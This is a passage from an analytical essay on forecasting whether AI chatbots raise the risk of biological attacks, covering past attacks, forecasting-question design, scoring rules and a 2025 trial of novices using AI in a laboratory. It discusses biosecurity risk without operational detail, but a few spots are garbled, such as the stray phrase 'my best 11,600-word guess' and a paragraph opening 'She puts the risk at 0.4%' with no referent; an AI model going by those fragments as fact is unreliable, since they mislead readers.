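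| Salmonella poisonings, Oregon | September 1984 | Autumn 1985 | Autumn 1985, with guilty pleas in 1986 |
| Anthrax letters, United States | September 2001 | October 2001 | August 2008 |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | 20 March 1995 | The same day | Police raids on 22 March, leader arrested on 16 May |

The Sverdlovsk outbreak was an accident at a military site, and it killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions within a year but had no way to inspect the site, and contaminated meat remained the official explanation until President Boris Yeltsin attributed the outbreak to military work. Two years later, a study in *Science* by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site on a single day. Because the outbreak was an accident, it would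 not have met even the first of the four findings. A government that had carried out an attack would have at least as much reason as the Soviet government did to obstruct an inquiry.

In Oregon, the obstacle was that the outbreak looked ordinary. Members of the Rajneeshee commune contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election, and 751 people fell ill. Laboratories identified the disease quickly, but health officials did not conclude that it had been spread deliberately until a year later, when the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. Without the falling-out inside the commune, the outbreak might have gone on being blamed on poor kitchen hygiene. Thomas Török and colleagues published the full epidemiological account in *JAMA* in 1997, thirteen years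 after the poisonings.

People soon knew the 2001 anthrax letters were an attack because the envelopes contained threats as well as spores. The letters killed five people and injured 17. The government took almost seven years to name the sender, and for a long time the FBI suspected a scientist whom the government later cleared. In August 2008, days after the Army researcher Bruce Ivins died, the Justice Department announced that he had been the sole attacker. It closed the case in February 2010. A year later, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. *my best 11,600-word guess* still marks his guilt as contested.

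Sarin makes people ill within minutes, so the victims of the Tokyo attack were all in the same few trains and stations, and the police had announced the name of the chemical before noon. They also already suspected Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had used sarin in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, but suspicion then fell on a local resident whose own wife was among the victims, and the police established the cult's guilt only after the Tokyo attack. A chemical attack is therefore usually quick to recognise, but identifying the attacker can be slow.

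Some attacks go unnoticed. Aum's failed biological attack of 1993 came to light only after the police moved against the cult in 1995, and until then 1993 would have counted as a quiet year. Missed attacks further weaken the evidence from quiet years. If investigators recognise only half of all attacks as human-caused, then at the specialists' rates it would take about 267 years without a recognised attack, instead of 133, to match the evidence from one recognised attack.

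Governments act before investigators finish. The United States passed a major law on bioterrorism in June 2002, more than six years before the Justice Department named Ivins. After an attack in which the attacker had used a chatbot, a government would probably act on that fact within months, before anyone had seriously examined whether the chatbot mattered. A question about uplift would then formally resolve too late to prevent the attack or guide the response to it.

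### RAND's bioengineering question

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on bioengineering, which forecasters have answered, illustrates these difficulties. It covers a pandemic, a *panzootic* (widespread animal disease) or an *epiphytotic* (widespread plant disease), and does not mention AI.

RAND's staff accept that forensic findings may not be conclusive, and their "highly likely" standard is lower than a criminal court's. They also decide borderline cases, since RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the team "sole discretion" over the correct answer. The criteria do not require staff to establish who was responsible, whether they meant it, or what tools they used, and the question requires none of the four findings needed to credit an attack to AI.

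Nicolò, a forecaster on the platform, objected that the criteria treat a pandemic as interchangeable with a "public health emergency of international concern", which the World Health Organization has declared for several outbreaks that never became pandemics. He thought the bar was even lower for plants, since the announcement of a new disease outbreak could be enough. He also thought plant disease might be far likelier than the other two routes to "yes", given how much plant engineering already goes on. He warned that without an admission or a known accident, scientists could take months or years to trace an outbreak's origin. After an outbreak in 2029, RAND's team might therefore have to choose between keeping the question open long after its closing date and resolving it "no" while the inquiry continued.

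The team excluded events from before the question opened, so no finding about the origins of COVID-19 can resolve the question. This is sensible, because otherwise the forecast would have mixed the risk of a future event with an argument about 2019. The origin of a new outbreak might also be disputed for years. Koblentz (2024) told a United States Senate committee that American intelligence agencies all agreed that the virus that causes COVID-19 was not developed as a weapon, and that most had determined that it was not genetically engineered. But more than four years after the pandemic began, they remained divided between natural spread from animals and a laboratory accident. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a book chapter on accidents and attacks, a 2024 survey found that most experts favoured a natural origin, while roughly 20% put the chance of some other origin above one half.

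The influenza pandemic that began in 1977 is a harder test. The strain had circulated in the 1950s, and the chapter gives a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading explanations. Either way, human activity probably caused the pandemic, though scientists still dispute how. If the same thing happened in 2028, RAND's question would probably resolve "no", because an old strain stored and released by mistake is not an engineered one.

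The RAND Forecasting Initiative's consensus forecast was still 7% at the start of February 2026. Spread evenly over the remaining time, that is about 1.8% a year, higher than the specialists' 1.5% for a world with more capable LLMs. The two figures are hard to compare because the specialists were estimating the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 human deaths, while a wheat disease that killed nobody could settle RAND's question.

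The 7% forecast can no longer change because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has shut down. Its site is now a read-only archive with scores for 298 of the 409 questions it published. The programme had moved from Georgetown to Maryland before it came to RAND. It is unclear whether anyone will settle the 2030 question. Years without an attack provide useful evidence only over decades, and this platform closed within two years of opening the question.

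Even if someone does settle it, the answer would say little about uplift. Each event in this table is invented and happens before 2030.

| Event | Uplift from AI | RAND's question |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered crop disease escapes from a research station that made no use of AI, and spreads widely | None | Yes |
| A skilled scientist engineers and releases a disease, using a chatbot only to tidy his notes | None | Yes |
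| A novice who could not have managed without AI spreads a disease that already exists in nature | Large | No |
| A novice who could not have managed without AI carries out a chemical attack | Large | No |
| AI triples the success rate of would-be attackers, but the police arrest all of them first | Large | No |

A "yes" could be only weak evidence of large uplift. Suppose that accidents, governments and skilled attackers give the question a 6% chance of resolving "yes" with no uplift at all, and that large uplift would add one percentage point. A "yes" is then 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, times as probable with large uplift as without it. Someone who thought large uplift was 50% likely would move to 54% after a "yes", while a "no" would multiply their odds by 0.99. If the other causes accounted for only 3 of the 7 points, the ratio for a "yes" would be 2.3, which would move 50% to 70%, but a "no" would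 still lower it only to 49%.

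## Scoring forecasts of attacks that may never happen

The official in the safeguard example benefited from a standing forecast only because she trusted the people who made it. But if one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an attack at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, their scores over a forty-year career may not show who was right.

### How little a Brier score reveals about rare events

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, then

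expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the forecast *p*, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, the forecaster's actual belief. She therefore expects her best score when she reports what she believes, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

For two forecasters who say 0.3% and 1.5% every year, the scores are:

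| | Says 0.3% | Says 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if the true risk is 0.3% | 0.002991 | 0.003135 |
| Expected score if the true risk is 1.5% | 0.014919 | 0.014775 |
| Actual score in a year without an attack | 0.000009 | 0.000225 |
| Actual score in a year with an attack | 0.994009 | 0.970225 |

Whichever forecaster is right, her expected advantage is 0.012², or 0.000144. If the two forecasts were 10% and 50%, also a fivefold difference, the advantage would be 0.16, more than a thousand times as large. A platform that paid $1,000 for every full point of score would pay about 14 cents a year for getting the attack question right, too little to justify spending an evening on it.

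Actual scores distinguish forecasters less well than the averages suggest. In every year without an attack, a forecaster who says 0.3% scores slightly better than one who says 1.5%, even if the true risk is 1.5%, and she needs about 110 such years to offset one attack. If the true risk is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance of ten years without an attack, which would leave her ahead even though her forecast was too low by a factor of five. If the true risk is 0.3%, the chance that she is ahead after ten years is 97%. An official who sees her ahead at that point has therefore learned almost nothing about which forecast is more accurate.

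*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends that tournaments about catastrophes score each forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier rule, someone who called an attack impossible scores 1 when it happens, hardly worse than the 0.994 of someone who said 0.3%. Under the logarithmic rule she scores minus infinity and can never recover. That is a good reason not to say zero, but forecasters still get feedback no sooner. A quiet year favours a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 0.012, and an attack favours the higher forecast by 1.61, so one attack still counts for as much as 133 quiet years. This matches the earlier calculation with likelihood ratios because the difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

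Pooling many kinds of rare event would help. With a hundred unrelated questions, all with a true probability of 0.3% or all with a true probability of 1.5%, the better forecaster would be ahead after one year about three times in four. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the forecasters he and his colleagues studied gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, which is some evidence of real skill in this range. But there are not a hundred independent kinds of biological attack, and someone who is good at judging the risk of coups or mass atrocities may not be good at judging the risk of a biological attack.

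### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait by scoring forecasters against each other. In the version that Karger and his co-authors set out in 2022, it works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and assign them at random to two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. Both teams get the same question, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years, and each discusses it internally.
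3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organisers compare her figure with that median and pay her more the smaller the squared distance between them.

The scores are ready within days. If the other team's median is 0.3% and she says 1.5%, the squared distance is 0.000144, the same small number as before. But it no longer depends on whether an attack occurs that year, so the organisers can scale it up until the prize is worth working for.

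Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another may guess what the others will guess and never think about pandemics at all. Karger and his co-authors illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Any answer they all settle on is stable, because a person who switches alone loses the prize.

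Two assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. Bob and Charlie must know that Anna will always do the work, and all three must expect serious work to lead to the same answer. Matching Anna's answer then requires working as hard as she does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) describes the accurate answer as a *Schelling point*, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

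Neither assumption is safe for attack risks. Careful people who study the same evidence can reach very different estimates. A team in a hurry may also be tempted to copy the specialists' 0.3%, which is published and easy to find. If each team expects the other to do this, both can submit that figure and collect the prize.

Karger and his co-authors name four ways in which forecasters could depart from honest effort, and propose a defence against each:

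- **Guessing at the other side's prejudices.** A forecaster who thinks the other team is obsessed with biological war can copy the obsession. The organisers therefore recruit people known for accuracy across many subjects, whose opinions are hard to guess.
- **Leaving out private knowledge.** Someone who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if the other team has not seen it. In a team of 50 whose members each have a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that nobody does is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
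- **Laziness.** The organisers require regular contributions to the team's discussion and hold contests for the best explanations.
- **Collusion.** Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers. Keeping the teams anonymous and adding more of them makes this harder.

The defence against forecasters leaving out private knowledge looks weakest for attacks. A former intelligence officer may know about a plot that no one on the other team could discover, however large the team. Under the rule, she scores better if she forecasts as if she did not know about it.

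Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring alongside questions that will eventually resolve. They pair each slow question with a second one that they can score immediately, which Karger and his co-authors call *shadowing*. For the Metaculus question about a synthetic biological attack, forecasters would also predict the other team's median forecast. They would get a score on that prediction this week and a score on their attack forecast at the end of 2029.

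The pairs let researchers measure how closely the quick scores agree with scores based on actual outcomes after one, two and three years, and so judge how far to trust the quick scores on questions that take decades to resolve, though forecasters may well feel that they are answering the same question twice. When the pairs are about attacks, the slow question in each pair will nearly always resolve "no", so the evidence would have to come from pairs about more common events, which may be less relevant to attacks.

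### What the 2021 experiment found

Karger, Monrad and colleagues ran the one large test of the method in June 2021 and reported it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They recruited people online, assigned them at random to three groups, and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. After exclusions for failed attention checks and similar problems, 1,284 people remained. One group competed for $100 prizes on closeness to the true outcome. Another competed for the same prizes on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who themselves competed on closeness to the outcome. The control group knew that its forecasts would not be scored and that a lottery would decide the prizes.

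The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. A more negative number means greater accuracy. Each person gave a central estimate and four other points showing the range of their uncertainty.

| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error over all five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
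| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against the superforecasters and people scored against the outcome did not differ detectably on the central estimate (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. Over all five points, the group scored against the superforecasters did somewhat worse than the group scored against the outcome (p = 0.03) but still beat the control group. The two groups spent about the same time on the survey, which suggests that scoring people against the superforecasters did not reduce their effort.

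This is good evidence that people who try to match a skilled panel forecast about as accurately as people who try to match reality. But the panel members were competing to predict reality, which tied the whole exercise to real outcomes. In a two-team contest about attacks, each team would be trying to match the other's forecasts. The ten quantities also resolved within four weeks, and none was a rare event with a yes-or-no answer.

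The researchers had tried the two-team version in the summer of 2020, when two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each estimated how thirteen policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled forecast of deaths without any new policy was too low. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the country reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though by only about 15% on average.

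The experiment did not test whether reciprocal scoring preserves accuracy over long horizons, the claim that matters most for questions that take years to resolve. That claim is only a projection in the 2022 paper. Karger and colleagues assume that accuracy is multiplied by a constant factor raised to the square root of the number of years ahead, and they set the factor at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. Five years out, an ordinary forecast would keep 53% of its short-run accuracy and a reciprocal one 79%. They reason that people are more careful when they expect a score within days than when they expect one in twenty years. In Tetlock's earlier tournaments, accuracy had faded fastest among experts who applied one big theory to five-year questions in their own field. But the two factors are guesses, and Karger and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how fast the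 link between reciprocal scoring and accuracy will fade.

### When both teams make the same mistake

Two teams can agree because both are right or because both made the same error, and they get the same score either way. Karger and his co-authors admit that agreement "may reflect shared misconceptions". They consider this problem worst for questions about what a policy would have achieved, because no later event can show whether the answer was right.

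The mathematical argument for honesty assumes that each forecaster's estimate may be too high or too low but is right on average. She wants to be close to both the truth and the other forecasters' estimates, and since theirs are also right on average, reporting her own estimate serves both aims. If everyone has read the same alarming articles and every estimate is 1.2 percentage points too high, reporting her own estimate is still her best move. When the true risk is 0.3%, both teams then report about 1.5%, and their agreement makes them look accurate. An official who trusts them buys the safeguard for 11 units a year, when doing without it would have cost her 3.

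Errors in that direction are plausible. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research finding that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that this avoidance can persist when researchers combine many people's estimates. Shared errors can also go in the opposite direction. Two teams drawn from the respondents to the biosecurity survey could have earned excellent reciprocal scores by agreeing on the wrong date for LLMs to match a top team of virologists.

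### Whether good short-run forecasters see the long run differently

If forecasters' scores on questions that resolve quickly showed whose judgement to trust on slower ones, the official could use the attack estimates of the people with the best records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also surveyed the biosecurity specialists, ran the largest test of this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to answer 172 questions on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported the scores.

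Participants who did well on those 38 questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks than those who did badly. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If the official had used only the most accurate participants' forecasts, the long-run estimate would therefore have been about the same.

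Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run risks despite this result, because the scores may have measured skill poorly. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and the Brier calculation shows that good and bad forecasters score nearly the same on such questions. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance even with all 169 participants. Partly for the same reason, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The scores did pick up large differences, since a comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, but superforecasters and experts scored about the same.

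Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, however. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had thought there was a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This is a reason for caution in relying on superforecasters for attack risks that depend on AI.

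The tournament also used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe. The median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% among all 30 AI experts and 3% among the five with the best reciprocal scores. Among superforecasters, the median was 2.13% overall and 1.82% for the top fifth.

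An official who sorted the experts by reciprocal score would therefore cut their estimate by three-quarters, while one who sorted participants by their accuracy on resolved questions would hardly change it. Hadshar gives a reason to be wary of the reciprocal scores. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their high scores may partly reflect knowing how the others think.

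The institute left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked about them in a one-off survey afterwards, in which the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.8%. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two. Because such emergencies are much more common than attacks, forecasts of them show much faster who forecasts well. A more relevant test, available sooner, is whether the people who best predicted the 2025 laboratory trial with novices estimated the risk of an attack differently from the other forecasters.

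## How well tests and laboratory trials track the risk of attack

The forecasters who best predicted the novice trial gave somewhat lower estimates of the danger than respondents overall. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. The median respondent put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Among the 15 whose predictions of the trial were most accurate, the median was 0.18%. This difference is much smaller than the disagreement among respondents. The middle half of all estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and even among the best 15 it ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

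Knowing who understood the trial best therefore does little to narrow estimates of the risk of attack. The trial's result might narrow them more, depending on how success in a laboratory relates to attacks.

### Skill and risk

People who call a test valid may mean that it measures a skill attackers need, or that its result should change estimates of how likely an attack is. The first claim does not imply the second, as an invented example from ordinary crime shows.

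Suppose the police in a small town want to know whether online videos are making burglary easier. They ask 100 residents to pick a lock, and 5 succeed. A year later, 25 succeed. Burglars do use lock-picking, and the test results are easy to check. But burglaries may still hardly rise, because most residents don't want to rob their neighbours and most burglars break a window. To find out whether the test tracks burglary, the police would have to compare the pass rate with the number of burglaries over several years.

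Biosecurity researchers can run the equivalent of the lock test, but attacks are too rare for them to make a comparison like the one with burglaries. All published figures that link a test result to the probability of an attack are therefore judgements that nobody has checked against attacks.

A test can also track risk without measuring anything an attacker needs. If the same progress in AI improves both exam scores and the practical help it gives, rising scores are a warning. This holds only while the two keep rising together, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from the novice trial.

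### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran for Active Site, a research non-profit, from June to August 2025. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies had been very short or had involved ten people at most. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They chose the models for their scores on written biology tests, and the companies' filters for dangerous biological requests were switched off.

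Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, using low-risk materials for five tasks that together imitate making a virus. The staff gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

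Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. This ratio is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Nine successes provide strong evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. If we assume the underlying success rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis, the result is nearly 40 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it multiplied novices' success by five, but only about 2.6 times as probable as if AI doubled their success. Someone who initially thought "no difference" and "a doubling" equally likely should still give the doubling a 28% chance.

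The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 153 people would have been plenty to detect that gap. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results task by task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
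|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but only the gap in growing cells came close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). When the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.025). Because they calculated p-values for four tasks, at least one would be as low as 0.059 about one time in five even if AI had no effect on any of them.

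Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, which estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They also divided the tasks into 22 small steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who gives up at an early step also misses all the later ones, so an early lead carries through. The researchers chose the combined model after seeing how few people had finished, so the 1.42 is better treated as a hint of a modest benefit than as a measurement.

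The averages also hide that success tended to come from the same few people. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA correctly and 12% produced the virus. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did. A successful attacker would presumably also be among the most able and persistent, and a trial of this size provides very little evidence about AI's effect on such people.

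### Why good exam scores didn't carry over

The models in the trial were already very good at exams. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models participants could use.

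Novices can use AI effectively on written biology problems, so an inability to use it does not fully explain the laboratory trial's weaker result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of these problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours' work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That entire interval lies above the trial's interval for a typical laboratory task, which ends at 2.62. The two ratios measure different things, but a reader who had seen only the written result would have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than it did in the trial.

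Novices using AI evidently got only part of what the models could offer, even on a test that involved no laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to look at, and those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

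The models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues at RAND and the non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right ingredients from a list on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far had chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which implied a 21% success rate at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several ingredients, with the right ones among them. According to their notebooks, only 29 people had used the right ingredients and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, and handwork may explain less of the failure than the original records suggested.

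If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The assumption is generous, because people who choose the wrong ingredients may also be less skilled at lab work, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those people would have done. Still, the estimate suggests that the limitations of mid-2025 models explain part of the trial's disappointing result. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

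The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with newer models. Active Site has committed to this, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published, and Rodriguez and colleagues still describe such studies as future work. Their reanalysis found better advice, but only in another written test, so it cannot settle whether novices with a 2026 model would finish more of the work.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view, since 55% of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, many more than the researchers had expected. But 93% of the same group failed to complete the core tasks in a laboratory that came with everything they needed, which supports the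 opposing view.

### What a written test can still rule out

For some years, companies could use a low exam score to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to turn a beginner into one. A high score was never as strong a sign of danger as a low score was of safety, and by 2025 the leading models scored high on most of the tests.

A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and, by the break-even rule, its decision value is zero. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that new models all pass many of the items in biology tests. Newer models have improved mostly on the hardest remaining items, which RAND's summary describes as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". The connection between those items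 and attacks is still a theory.

Laboratory trials are much harder to pass, but they are slow. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick written tests in between. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models whose files anyone can download.

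The trial was easier than an attack in several ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, keep their work secret or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the harmless virus in the trial is simpler to make than the ones that worry specialists. But participants had only 156 hours, while an attacker could spend a year. They also had only four hours' training in using AI and could not ask another person for help.

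These differences affect how many people succeed. Their effect on uplift is harder to guess, because it depends on whether AI helps more with the parts the researchers left out or with the parts they included. Righetti says we do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. He adds that the trial covers only one kind of danger, a novice using AI to do laboratory work, and that studies of AI helping teams of experts will be much harder to run.

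### Specialists on what a test score means

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists directly estimated how advances in AI would affect risk. They gave *conditional forecasts*, probabilities that assume a particular advance has happened, for thirteen possible advances. Of these specialists, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The 22 generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

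The specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the written test, but only to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a demanding virology task in the laboratory. These estimates are hard to reconcile. Good test results are worrying mainly because they might lead to practical ability, so the practical ability should be much more alarming. The 0.25-point difference may be noise among 46 people. But even equal estimates would imply that the specialists treated the written test as a nearly perfect proxy for laboratory skill, and the novice trial has since shown that it was not, at least for the models of 2025.

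She puts the risk at 0.4% in a world with both jailbreaking defences and gene-synthesis screening, which means the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. This estimate is also a judgement, and no one has tested the measures against an attacker.

o3 matched the virologists on the written test years before most respondents expected, so the median specialist's forecast, taken literally, should have moved to 1.5% in 2025. Yet the people Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year gave a median of 0.3% for an outcome that was, if anything, slightly broader.

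The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the gap. The conditional question is another reason to expect one. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists in the 2030s, if asked to suppose it happens by early 2026, will imagine that AI has improved much faster than she expected at everything, including practical help. Her 1.5% forecast assumes all of that progress, so it no longer applied when the test result arrived without the rest. A conditional forecast reflects what people expect to accompany an event, which can be quite different from what the event causes.

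### What the trial did to forecasts of risk

Parry and colleagues had a better test of how people use laboratory evidence, because they questioned most of the same people before and after the result. Beforehand, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest to the result, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest from it, with 30% and 40%. The groups of respondents were so small, though, that chance may explain the differences between them.

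Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had expected AI to more than double novices' success and had learned that it apparently had no effect, yet nearly half did not change their forecast. That is not unreasonable, because the trial tested 2025 models and the forecast was about 2028.

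Respondents also considered a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of the people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, a fivefold difference, the median respondent would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. That is slightly more than twice the 0.3% for a repeat that again found no large uplift. If 50% of the people with AI succeeded, the median estimate would be 1.3%.

One explanation is that the respondents thought success in a supplied laboratory only partly reflects what attackers could do. Another is that much of the 0.3% comes from sources other than novices. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as "human-caused" along with deliberate ones, and governments and trained scientists could also cause an outbreak. If these other sources account for 0.2 percentage points and novices for 0.1, multiplying the novices' share by five gives a total of 0.7%, equal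 to the respondents' figure, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%, close to their 1.3%.

The explanations have very different implications for AI policy. If the respondents doubted the trial, they expect the risk from novices to roughly double after a fivefold gain. If they were adding up separate sources, they expect that risk to rise fivefold, but the total also includes accidents, which hide most of the rise. The published medians fit either explanation, and asking separately about accidents and attacks would have helped tell them apart.

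The official in the safeguard example buys when the yearly risk is above 1.1%, so even a fivefold gain in the laboratory would not be enough for her. She would hold off at 0.7% and buy at 1.3%. Interpolating between the respondents' figures, about 42% of the novices with AI would have to succeed before a repeat of the trial changed her decision. The median respondent expects 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the respondents are right about both the trial and the risk, the repeat is worth almost nothing to her. It could be worth something to an official whose safeguard costs 2 units instead of 8. He would buy at a risk of 0.5%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%, and a quarter of the respondents expect a rate at least that high by 2030.

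Forecasts of laboratory success by people in this field deserve some suspicion. They expected AI to take until after 2030 to pass a test it passed in 2025, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. These errors went in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether their next forecast will be too high or too low.

### Righetti's model

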